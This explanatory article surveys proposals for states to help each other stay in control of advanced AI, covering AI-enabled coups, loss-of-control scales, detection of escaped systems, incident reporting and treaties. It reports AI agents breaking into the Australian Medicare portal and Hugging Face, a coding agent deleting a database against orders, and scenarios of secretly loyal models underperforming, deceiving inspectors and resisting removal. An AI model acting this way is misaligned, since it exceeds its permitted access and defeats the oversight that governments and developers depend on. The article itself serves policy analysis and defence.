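# How states could help each other stay in control of advanced AI: proposed institutions, verification and commitments

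## What governability means and how AI could weaken it

Governability is a state's continuing ability to use its lawful institutions, such as legislatures, courts, ministries, police and armed forces, to make and carry out decisions, including decisions about AI. Advanced AI could weaken it in two ways. The first is misuse against governance, in which people use AI to seize, subvert or disable a government. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems begin to act outside human direction in a way that is costly, very difficult or impossible to reverse. Researchers have suggested that states help each other against both dangers by warning one another, providing technical aid, accepting limits that others can check, or sharing access to the strongest systems. A standing arrangement of this kind is called a mutual support mechanism, and most exist only as proposals.

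Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the processing they do. Engineers often measure that processing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces the model weights, a long list of numbers that lets whoever holds it run or alter the model.

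Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite an analysis by the research group Epoch in which training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP become feasible by 2030, 10,000 times the compute used for models of the time. Few organisations could pay for such a run. But they also report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has halved roughly every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a given capability needs one sixty-fourth of the compute four years later. More people can then build it, and a government that restrains AI by monitoring large data centres loses some control.

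Bullock and colleagues use the word "governability" without defining it, and it is easily confused with three related ideas. One is sovereignty, a state's independence from other states. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has been independent since 1960, yet the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), treat it as their example of a state too weak to govern. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used the kind of AI behind chatbots to score countries' political histories. It gave Congo about 3.2 for the strength of both state and society, compared with 5.7 for state and 6.4 for society in Colombia. These scores are a model's reading of history, so they illustrate the book's categories more than they test them. Conversely, a state that binds itself by treaty gives up some freedom of action but may govern just as well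 as before.

A state's governability is also different from the survival of a particular government. A cabinet that leaves office after losing an election has lost power because the institutions work. A president who replaces the civil service with software that obeys only him might stay in office for decades even though the state is no longer governable, because officials ignore the laws that parliament passes.

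A governable state can still be badly governed. Lawful institutions can make cruel or foolish decisions and carry them out efficiently, and an autocracy with working ministries is governable in the sense used here. Governability is therefore a limited goal for foreign assistance, because a friendly state that protects another's ability to govern may be protecting a ruler from his own citizens.

### Two ways out of the workable middle

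Bullock and colleagues build on Acemoglu and Robinson's picture of liberty as a narrow corridor in which state and society are both strong and each restrains the other. Acemoglu and Robinson describe two kinds of failure outside the corridor and name them after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's image of the sovereign state. Under a "despotic Leviathan" the state overpowers society, and their examples include China after 1949 and Iran after 1979. Under an "absent Leviathan" the state is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. Staying in the corridor takes continual effort because officials and citizens both push for more power, and a new technology can shift the balance without anyone having planned it. Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental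 tasks, and they think it could shift the balance in either direction.

AI could make a state more despotic by lowering the cost of watching people. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and measurement has always needed staff. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, which found that the bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraph lines let politicians monitor distant officials. AI could cut the cost of monitoring much further. Police now look through street-camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but a model can analyse it continuously. Laws that assume some leniency would then be enforced every time. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop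 signs at empty junctions. The US road-safety regulator recalled it in 2022, though human drivers regularly do the same and officers use their discretion. Automation can also move decisions within government from many officials to one central system, which gives whoever instructs that system control over all those decisions.

The powerless state comes about if AI spreads faster outside government than within it. Companies and individuals could use AI to build financial structures and false identities that officials cannot untangle, and hostile groups could use it to manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency. Hammond argued that liberal governments are especially exposed, because constitutions restrict what the state may do with AI while private bodies face fewer restrictions and adopt it sooner. Official adoption can be slow. In one field evaluation that Bullock and colleagues cite,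 a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

A weaker state would not necessarily leave people freer. Hammond compares Switzerland, which is decentralised but orderly, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left room for the Taliban to impose order on its own terms. He also expects state weakness to invite the opposite failure, because governments that come to see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will want to clamp down hard.

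The framework cannot establish how likely either outcome is. It relies largely on analogies with the printing press and industrialisation, and it allows for the possibility that AGI could make agencies more competent and fairer, for instance by replacing the crude software that sends tax audits disproportionately to poor families. The corridor is also a theory of liberty, which only partly overlaps with governability. A despotic state whose institutions still function under its own laws is outside the corridor but remains governable. It stops being governable when its ruler no longer needs those institutions, which depends on how far AI can replace the people in them.

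### Misuse against governance

That replacement is central to an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by using AI for work that once needed many willing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. It describes three risk factors.

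One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which could arise without a plot. In one scenario, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which prevails in a conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. A better rule is hard to write because a machine that refuses unlawful orders must judge what is lawful, even in a constitutional crisis where the authorities themselves disagree. A partly automated army could be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

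Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group while it works normally for its official users. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about executives at AI companies. An executive who has replaced human researchers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. By the time a defence ministry inspects a system it is buying, the AI systems that helped make it may already be working to get it through the inspection.

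The remaining factor is exclusive access to systems that excel at weapons design, hacking, strategy or persuasion. Rivals could keep each other in check if many people had such systems, but access may become concentrated because training costs are rising, automated research could widen a leader's advantage, and governments may merge projects for security. Within a project, access may shrink to a few executives or officials. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, and some may never be released, so power could build up there without outsiders noticing. The factors can also reinforce each other. A person with sole access to the best research systems can build secret loyalties into AI systems that nobody else has the tools to find, and a secretly loyal system can create exclusive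 access by underperforming for everyone except the person it serves.

This is scenario analysis that assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. The two loyalty factors also assume that governments and armies deploy such systems widely. Forethought concedes that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model at that time would have been very difficult, and that detection methods will improve too. The argument therefore requires either that a leading developer has much better AI than its auditors, or that the auditors lack access to the model's internals and training data. Secret loyalties look much less threatening where several developers have similar capabilities and outsiders can inspect their work. Exclusive access is the most basic of the three worries because it creates the gap in ability between a developer and its auditors.

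Foreign states can exploit the same weaknesses. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. It also warns that an attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some of a country's autonomous weapons and take over others. A country that buys its AI abroad is more exposed because it relies on a supply chain that its own inspectors may never see. Subversion could also weaken a government's ability to make decisions without a coup, for example through manipulated elections or software that gives a ministry subtly bad advice.

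Most of the safeguards Forethought suggests, such as audits for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers, are for companies and governments to adopt domestically. Its analysis still leaves one path from misuse to loss of control. A coup leader might rely on AI systems that only appear obedient, and the coup could succeed until those systems took power for themselves.

### Loss of control

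*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, gives the most broadly based assessment of this danger. The states at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, in the UK, mandated the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition covers a slow and ruinous recovery, which the 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path to regaining control" had left uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the distinction between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible".

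Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, found existing definitions of loss of control too loose for policymakers to use. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that cheats on a test. The researchers reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They used these to derive three degrees of loss of control.

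Deviation covers harm that is limited and easy to contain. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control. Bounded loss of control does great damage but can be contained, though perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Staff take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. Strict loss of control is permanent and of maximum severity, with human extinction as the main example. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict.

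The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They present their boundaries as approximate, and there are further reasons for caution in applying them to governability. A loss that the United States could absorb might cripple a small state. Money is also a poor measure of political damage, since an AI system that quietly steered a ministry's decisions could cause little financial damage and still remove the state's ability to govern itself. The scheme treats severity and persistence as separate dimensions but uses the same economic estimate for both, so its 12 scenarios do not show whether the two can vary independently. The three degrees are useful as vocabulary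 but would make a poor automatic trigger for international action.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Somebody in control must be able to choose and revise goals, sense what is happening and intervene, draw on enough resources to cope with disturbances, and keep subordinates' goals in line with the main one. On this account, control is always relative to a person or group and to a level, so an engineer can lose control of a program while the company keeps control of its business. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them achieving their goals.

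The table puts that question to the cases so far.

| Case | Who has lost control | Who now has it | Level affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system deletes a database | The user and the company's engineers | Nobody | One company's data |
| An AI system locks administrators out of infrastructure | Operators, and the government in part | Nobody, or the AI system within that network | Essential services; the state can still order a shutdown |
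| Military robots help a president to defy the law | Parliament, courts and citizens | The president | The state, although the robots obey him |
| A ministry's AI has a secret loyalty | The ministry, without knowing it | The hidden master | Government decisions |
| Strict loss of control | Everyone | No human being | Humanity as a whole |

In the president's case, nobody has lost control of the AI systems. They do what their commander wants, and they would pass a test that checked only whether they follow human instructions. Misuse and loss of control therefore need separate treatment, even though both can end governability. However, Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that, as they accept, it has existed for a long time. Their definition therefore cannot identify which events deserve an international alarm. Apollo's narrower degrees of loss of control are better suited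 to that purpose.

The evidence for the more serious degrees remains partial, because experiments have tested components of the danger but nobody has demonstrated the whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. It found early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control, and noted that experts disagree about its likelihood and severity. The report was published in February 2026, before AI agents' break-ins at outside organisations became public that summer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dated August, describes growing evidence, including systems that use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios,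 but still judges these abilities insufficient for loss of control. It also points out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, in which case the danger would not depend on the system escaping its developers.

Some lawmakers have acted without waiting for more evidence. California's Senate Bill 53, now law, requires frontier developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. The EU code lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. None of these measures provides for one state to help another.

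### Why one state's precautions may not suffice

One state's carelessness can harm others that take precautions. Stix and colleagues argue that strict loss of control could begin in one country or a few and would affect every nation, so each has a selfish interest in the others' precautions. Model weights are data, so a thief can copy them and run the model in a country whose laws never applied to its developer. Cyberattacks cross borders just as easily. Forethought adds that if rapid progress gave one country extreme dominance, the leaders of a successful coup there could go on to control much of the rest of the world, including countries that had protected their own armies and ministries well.

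The case for mutual support has limits, because many limited incidents would stay within a region and a government can do a good deal alone to control who commands its robots or how many suppliers its army uses. It is strongest where the danger arises abroad and the victim cannot inspect its source. It is weakest where a ruler is misusing AI at home, since the government that would have to ask for help may itself be the threat.

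Some proposals for dealing with this would have states help each other detect and contain AI emergencies, much as they might after other disasters. Others would set agreed limits on dangerous development, with verification (methods for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment). More ambitious proposals would place the most capable systems under shared control, and there is a smaller literature on how outsiders might support a country against an AI-enabled coup. The view opposed to all of these is that a state should rely on its own strength, its close allies and deterrence. One version of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), means threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. These positions come from separate bodies of work, and people who support one may reject another.

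## Mutual aid in detecting and handling AI emergencies

Emergency help is the least demanding kind of mutual support, since it would not require any state to stop building AI. States would warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, share evidence about the cause and lend specialists to a country that could not cope alone. Some laws already require AI companies to report incidents, and in September 2026 the United States announced an AI incident channel with China, but no treaty obliges one state to help another in an AI emergency.

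Starting with mutual aid has the advantage that states give up little. A limit on training would make the United States and China give up something both want, and each would need proof that the other was complying. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think this makes binding limits close to impossible for now. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to accept foreign constraints, while China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. A promise to warn each other of AI emergencies requires neither concession. Two governments can appoint contact officers by exchanging letters, without a comprehensive treaty and even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

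Mutual aid would also benefit states that build no frontier AI. They have little to offer in a negotiation over limits, yet their hospitals, ports and ministries depend on the same networks as other states'. When an AI system causes trouble there, much of the evidence may be on a company's servers in another country. The leading powers would benefit too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that an AI system could entrench itself in many countries, so governments would have to coordinate or else violate each other's sovereignty. To get a foreign data centre switched off in an emergency, officials would need a contact in that country who can be reached at any hour.

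### From detection to recovery

Developers are the most likely to detect an incident first, because they hold the records of what their systems did. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that early warning relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checks by independent evaluators. A system may behave differently in use than in tests. Models with published weights are even harder to monitor.

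Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked for ways to detect loss of control without AI companies' cooperation. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and non-proliferation intelligence, and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They prioritized three methods. Analysts could search conversations that users post online for signs of deception, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already does. They could use public records of internet addresses and security certificates to spot a system copying itself to new servers. They could also compare what a system told its operators with what it did.

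The interviewees had most confidence in a signal from network traffic. A highly capable agent that escapes still has to run its reasoning on some computer, and only a few cloud companies run frontier models, so unexplained traffic to those companies might reveal it. Bollinger and colleagues write that analysts can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but their table rates the feasibility of doing so as medium, and of detecting replication as low unless regulators grant access. These lower ratings are more believable, since network operators and cloud companies hold most of the data. An experimental model running in its developer's own data centre might never contact an outside provider.

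Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed case. They suggest an international monitoring body, federated across countries and independent of the AI companies, which philanthropists could fund immediately. It would have no power to demand data, but it would give states without frontier developers their own, if incomplete, source of warning.

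When a developer learns of an AI incident, someone has to notify the states at risk. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* counts three jurisdictions that require AI incident reporting: California, New York and the EU, though New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Reports under these laws go to the jurisdiction's own authorities, and none of the laws creates a general duty to tell a foreign government that an AI system has hacked one of its ministries. Hotlines are a partial remedy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggested that the US government use expert-staffed hotlines and regular interviews with developers' staff.

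A hotline is useful only if people know when to call. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* drafts a procedure. Officials first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls in an excluded area, such as military use. They then check it against a short list of events that call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, including theft of model weights, a developer losing control of its system, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They grade everything else on a five-level severity scale, and also ask whether an incident below the threshold needs cross-border work to contain it. The early triggers are sensible because no single party can see the full danger at that stage. But excluding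 military use would leave out some of the systems best able to threaten another state.

Attribution means working out which AI system caused the harm, who ran it and whether anyone instructed it to do so. This matters because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate. National cyber agencies would lead the work under their domestic powers, but they would need the developer's logs, which they may have no right to demand from a company abroad. States already make joint statements blaming others for cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for AI crises, with shared intelligence and joint investigations. They cite Covid-19 as a warning, because disputes over the origin of the virus turned a shared threat into an argument about blame.

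Containment depends on whoever controls the machines, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a network operator. The government of the territory where the machines are located can compel them to act if its law allows. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to establish these powers in advance, with defined conditions that activate them automatically and court oversight to guard against abuse. National preparation is uneven. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Future Society finds no US federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

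The right response also depends on the kind of failure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. If automated systems push each other into a spiral, disconnecting them ends it, so engineers can install automatic cut-offs beforehand, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an adversarial system, responders would escalate from isolating particular machines to closing networks and, in the worst case, shutting down power supplies, which would cause catastrophic harm. A foreign government would want very good evidence before agreeing to that. The scheme leaves detection, verification and geopolitics aside, so it does not explain how to persuade a government to agree.

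Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that cross-border teams of experts provide technical assistance by diagnosing an emergency and helping to limit it, much as the World Health Organization convenes specialists during outbreaks. They think the international network of AI safety and security institutes is the most workable host for these teams, starting among allies that already share intelligence. The network's members, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, currently do scientific work together, cooperating on benchmarks and testing models. Some have agreements with frontier developers that give them unusual access. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It runs no emergency service and cannot give orders to companies or governments.

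Some of the network's members have little power at home either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a body that would test models, share information and join the network. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* put the body's funding at A$30 million and noted that it would be advisory, with no statutory powers. Poorer states may have no institute. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis hubs for them, with shared facilities for monitoring and forensic work.

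Recovery would fall to infrastructure operators and ordinary disaster agencies under existing national law. It cannot safely begin as soon as the incident appears to be over, because an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* would therefore have responders eliminate the threat before they relax containment. States could help each other by sharing spare equipment and reserves of food or medicine, which would also make leaders less afraid to order a shutdown. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If he is right, recovery capacity would be used regularly, not just after one great catastrophe.

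### Drafting agreements before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect serious international rules on AI to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse for governments than cooperating, so they want diplomats to have the texts ready beforehand. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. US-led negotiators had drafted a phase-down years earlier, so governments could move fairly quickly once the politics changed.

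An "off-the-shelf" AI agreement, which is still only a recommendation, would fix its scope and main obligations in advance. States could choose the modules that fit the crisis, and existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. Pre-agreed red lines would define unacceptable risks, and crossing one would trigger a set procedure. If somebody used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, states would have to report the threat. Some of the recommended measures need no new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to AI-driven market failures, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

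The historical evidence comes mainly from three cases. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked because the crisis harmed all the main parties, institutions already existed, experts agreed on the problem and somebody had authority to act. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks led countries to strengthen their cyber agencies. Covid-19 was global and urgent, but it led to few lasting arrangements. Three cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most, and an AI emergency may not harm all the main parties. An American company's system might damage only one smaller country, and the US government would then feel much less pressure to act than it did when its own banks were failing.

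A ready-made treaty also requires states to settle its main obligations now, even though the same paper says that political conditions prevent agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by postponing the hardest parts (enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty) until a crisis. The simpler items, such as contact lists, evidence formats and rehearsals, depend much less on a political breakthrough. RAND has begun rehearsals on the American side with its Day After AGI exercises, in which participants play senior US officials advising on a response to an AI crisis.

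### What older assistance agreements require

Governments have made similar promises about nuclear accidents, chemical weapons and cybercrime, with uneven results. The nuclear promises followed a failure to warn other countries. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce an accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

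The notification convention applies to civil nuclear accidents that may spread significant radiation across a border. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also keep a contact point available at all times. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, and it lets each state choose whether to report nuclear weapons accidents.

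Under the assistance convention, a state can ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. The states it asks must promptly decide whether they can help, but they may refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, which makes the arrangement easier to accept. Brazil used the convention in 1987 after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy device, and foreign specialists came to help treat the victims. The IAEA now keeps a register of teams and equipment that states are prepared to send.

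Notification has been less reliable than assistance. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no country had reported under the nuclear notification treaty. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. An AI incident would release nothing that neighbouring countries could measure in the air, so a similar convention for AI would depend more on honest reporting.

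Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to a guarantee. Each member must either pay into an assistance fund, agree to supply help on demand, or declare what help it could offer. A state can request assistance if it believes somebody has used chemical weapons against it or is threatening to. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must open an investigation within 24 hours and complete it within another 72, unless the investigation needs more time. The executive council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide by simple majority whether to provide further help. Together, these steps can take six days, or longer if the investigation is extended. If there are clearly victims who need immediate help, the head of the organisation can act before the council votes.

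States have used Article X mostly to get training and protective equipment, as Ukraine has done since Russia's invasion in 2022, so the emergency timetable has been little tested. Also, only governments can request assistance, so the article did not help Syrians whose own government had attacked them with chemical weapons. The same problem would affect aid requested during a coup.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has around 80 parties, is the closest technical precedent. Each party must have a contact point available 24 hours a day that can give technical advice, help to locate suspects and have data preserved. The data must be kept for at least 60 days to give the other state time to request it formally. In 2014 the convention's committee found that formal requests commonly took six to 24 months, so investigators could wait a year to read evidence that had been preserved quickly.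 States in a similar network for AI emergencies would probably face the same delay unless they agreed in advance which logs they could share immediately.

All three systems place the duty on states. With frontier AI, a private company may be the only party that knows what happened, and its government cannot warn others unless the company informs it.

### The Medicare breach as a test

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government messages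 to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 18 June to 12 August | 55 days |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to Australia's signals intelligence agency learning of it | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
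| Email to the AI Safety Institute learning of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first two intervals add up to the 84 days reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so the total is 83 days by local dates. OpenAI may have discovered the breach before 12 August, so the second interval was at least 29 days. The company attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

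Australia has a 72-hour deadline for reporting ransomware payments, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. If the same deadline had run from OpenAI's discovery of the breach, notice would have been due by 15 August. Notice actually came 26 days later, so meeting the deadline would have cut the total delay from 84 days to 58. Notice would have been due by 17 August under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's usual limit of 15 days for critical safety incidents.

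These comparisons are hypothetical because the Australian rule covers ransom payments, and reports under the EU and Californian rules go to EU and Californian authorities. California also defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, none of which seems to fit this case. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law, as CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported in November.

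A deadline that starts at discovery would also not have shortened the first 55 days, which were almost two-thirds of the delay. To shorten that period, developers would have to review their agents' activity sooner, or websites would have to recognise intrusions themselves. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

The government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and they saw the message about 35 hours after it arrived. Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, more than five days after the email. On 19 September a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, and the agency's security chief said it had not. The prime minister's office learned of the breach the same day. A treaty could require every member to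 maintain a monitored contact point and a list of officials to call. This would cost little and would have helped here.

OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and officials rated the impact as low. The incident was a deviation on the scale from Stix and colleagues, well short of loss of control. It therefore tested communication more than containment, and the communication failures would have been alarming if the agent had still been active.

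Australia has since accepted the recommendations of a government review and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The bill would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a regulator would enforce this requirement. The duty described in CNA's report falls on companies, so other governments would still have to decide whether to warn Australia about incidents they knew of.

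In July the victim raised the alarm before the developer knew it was responsible. OpenAI's agents compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI made this public on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note from the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The victim's monitoring helped the developer identify its agents sooner, within nine days of the start of the July attack, compared with 55 days in the Medicare case.

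### Concealment

States and companies have good reasons to hide an incident. Reporting it may reveal a secret programme, show enemies a weakness or embarrass a minister, and the nuclear record suggests that the temptation remains even when a treaty requires reporting. Victims can be reluctant too. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement.

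Confidential notification partly addresses this problem by letting one government warn another without telling the public. Incentives to disclose could also help. The aggregated HeadTopics news story *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. States could adopt a similar rule among themselves, offering help to those that disclose emergencies promptly and treating silence as a reason to suspect the worst.

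Neither measure would persuade a government to reveal a failure in a secret weapons project. Other states would need their own means of detecting it, and the open-source methods are weakest where a system runs on closed military networks. The objection is weaker for commercial AI because several parties usually hold evidence, including the victim, the cloud company and the developer's employees, and a law can require some of them to disclose it. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels through which employees can report what their company has not.

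### Help that comes too late

The other serious objection is that an AI failure could be over before help arrived. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's emergency timetable can run to six days, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that some failures could move faster than people can make decisions. Somani and colleagues add that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A visiting team of experts could not help if regaining control were impossible.

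Before an emergency, states could help each other install automatic cut-offs, secure power stations against remote takeover and rehearse the loss of a network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that such preparation could make recovery from some failures very costly rather than impossible, since even a highly capable AI system cannot override a physical switch it has no way to reach. The draft escalation procedure would also save time by sending warnings before anyone had confirmed harm.

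A fast response matters less if trouble builds slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden break and proposes seven warning signs, including covert pursuit of other goals and manipulation of operators. This judgement concerns systems nobody has yet seen, and a gradual change can go unnoticed, as the Medicare breach did for 55 days. The case for mutual aid is therefore strongest for failures that take days or weeks to spread and leave a government able to ask for help. Mutual aid offers little protection against a fast, irreversible failure, which states would have to prevent by restricting the development or use of the systems that could cause it.

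## Agreed limits on dangerous AI development

No treaty in force limits the capabilities of the AI systems that states or companies may build. Researchers have proposed several such treaties to prevent failures that emergency aid could not reverse. If an AI system could resist every attempt to stop it, the only protection would be to ensure that nobody builds it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the strongest version of this argument. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, and concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers do not write such a system's goals by hand. Training adjusts billions of weights, and nobody can reliably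 tell from the weights how the system would behave in an unfamiliar situation. This is tolerable today because engineers can find failures and correct them. With a system able to take over, the first serious failure would be permanent, so a control method would have to work the first time on systems more capable than any it had been tested on.

Scher and colleagues add that nobody can predict before training what a model will be able to do, so governments that wait for a dangerous model may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. In 2025 they also estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, another developer would reach the same point in perhaps two years.

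The argument depends most on the claim that nobody will have learned to control such systems before somebody builds one. Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend this claim in the 2026 conference version of their paper. They point to current models that cheat on tasks and lie to users. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents, all researchers from leading AI conferences, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows that worry is common in the field, but it does not measure the danger.

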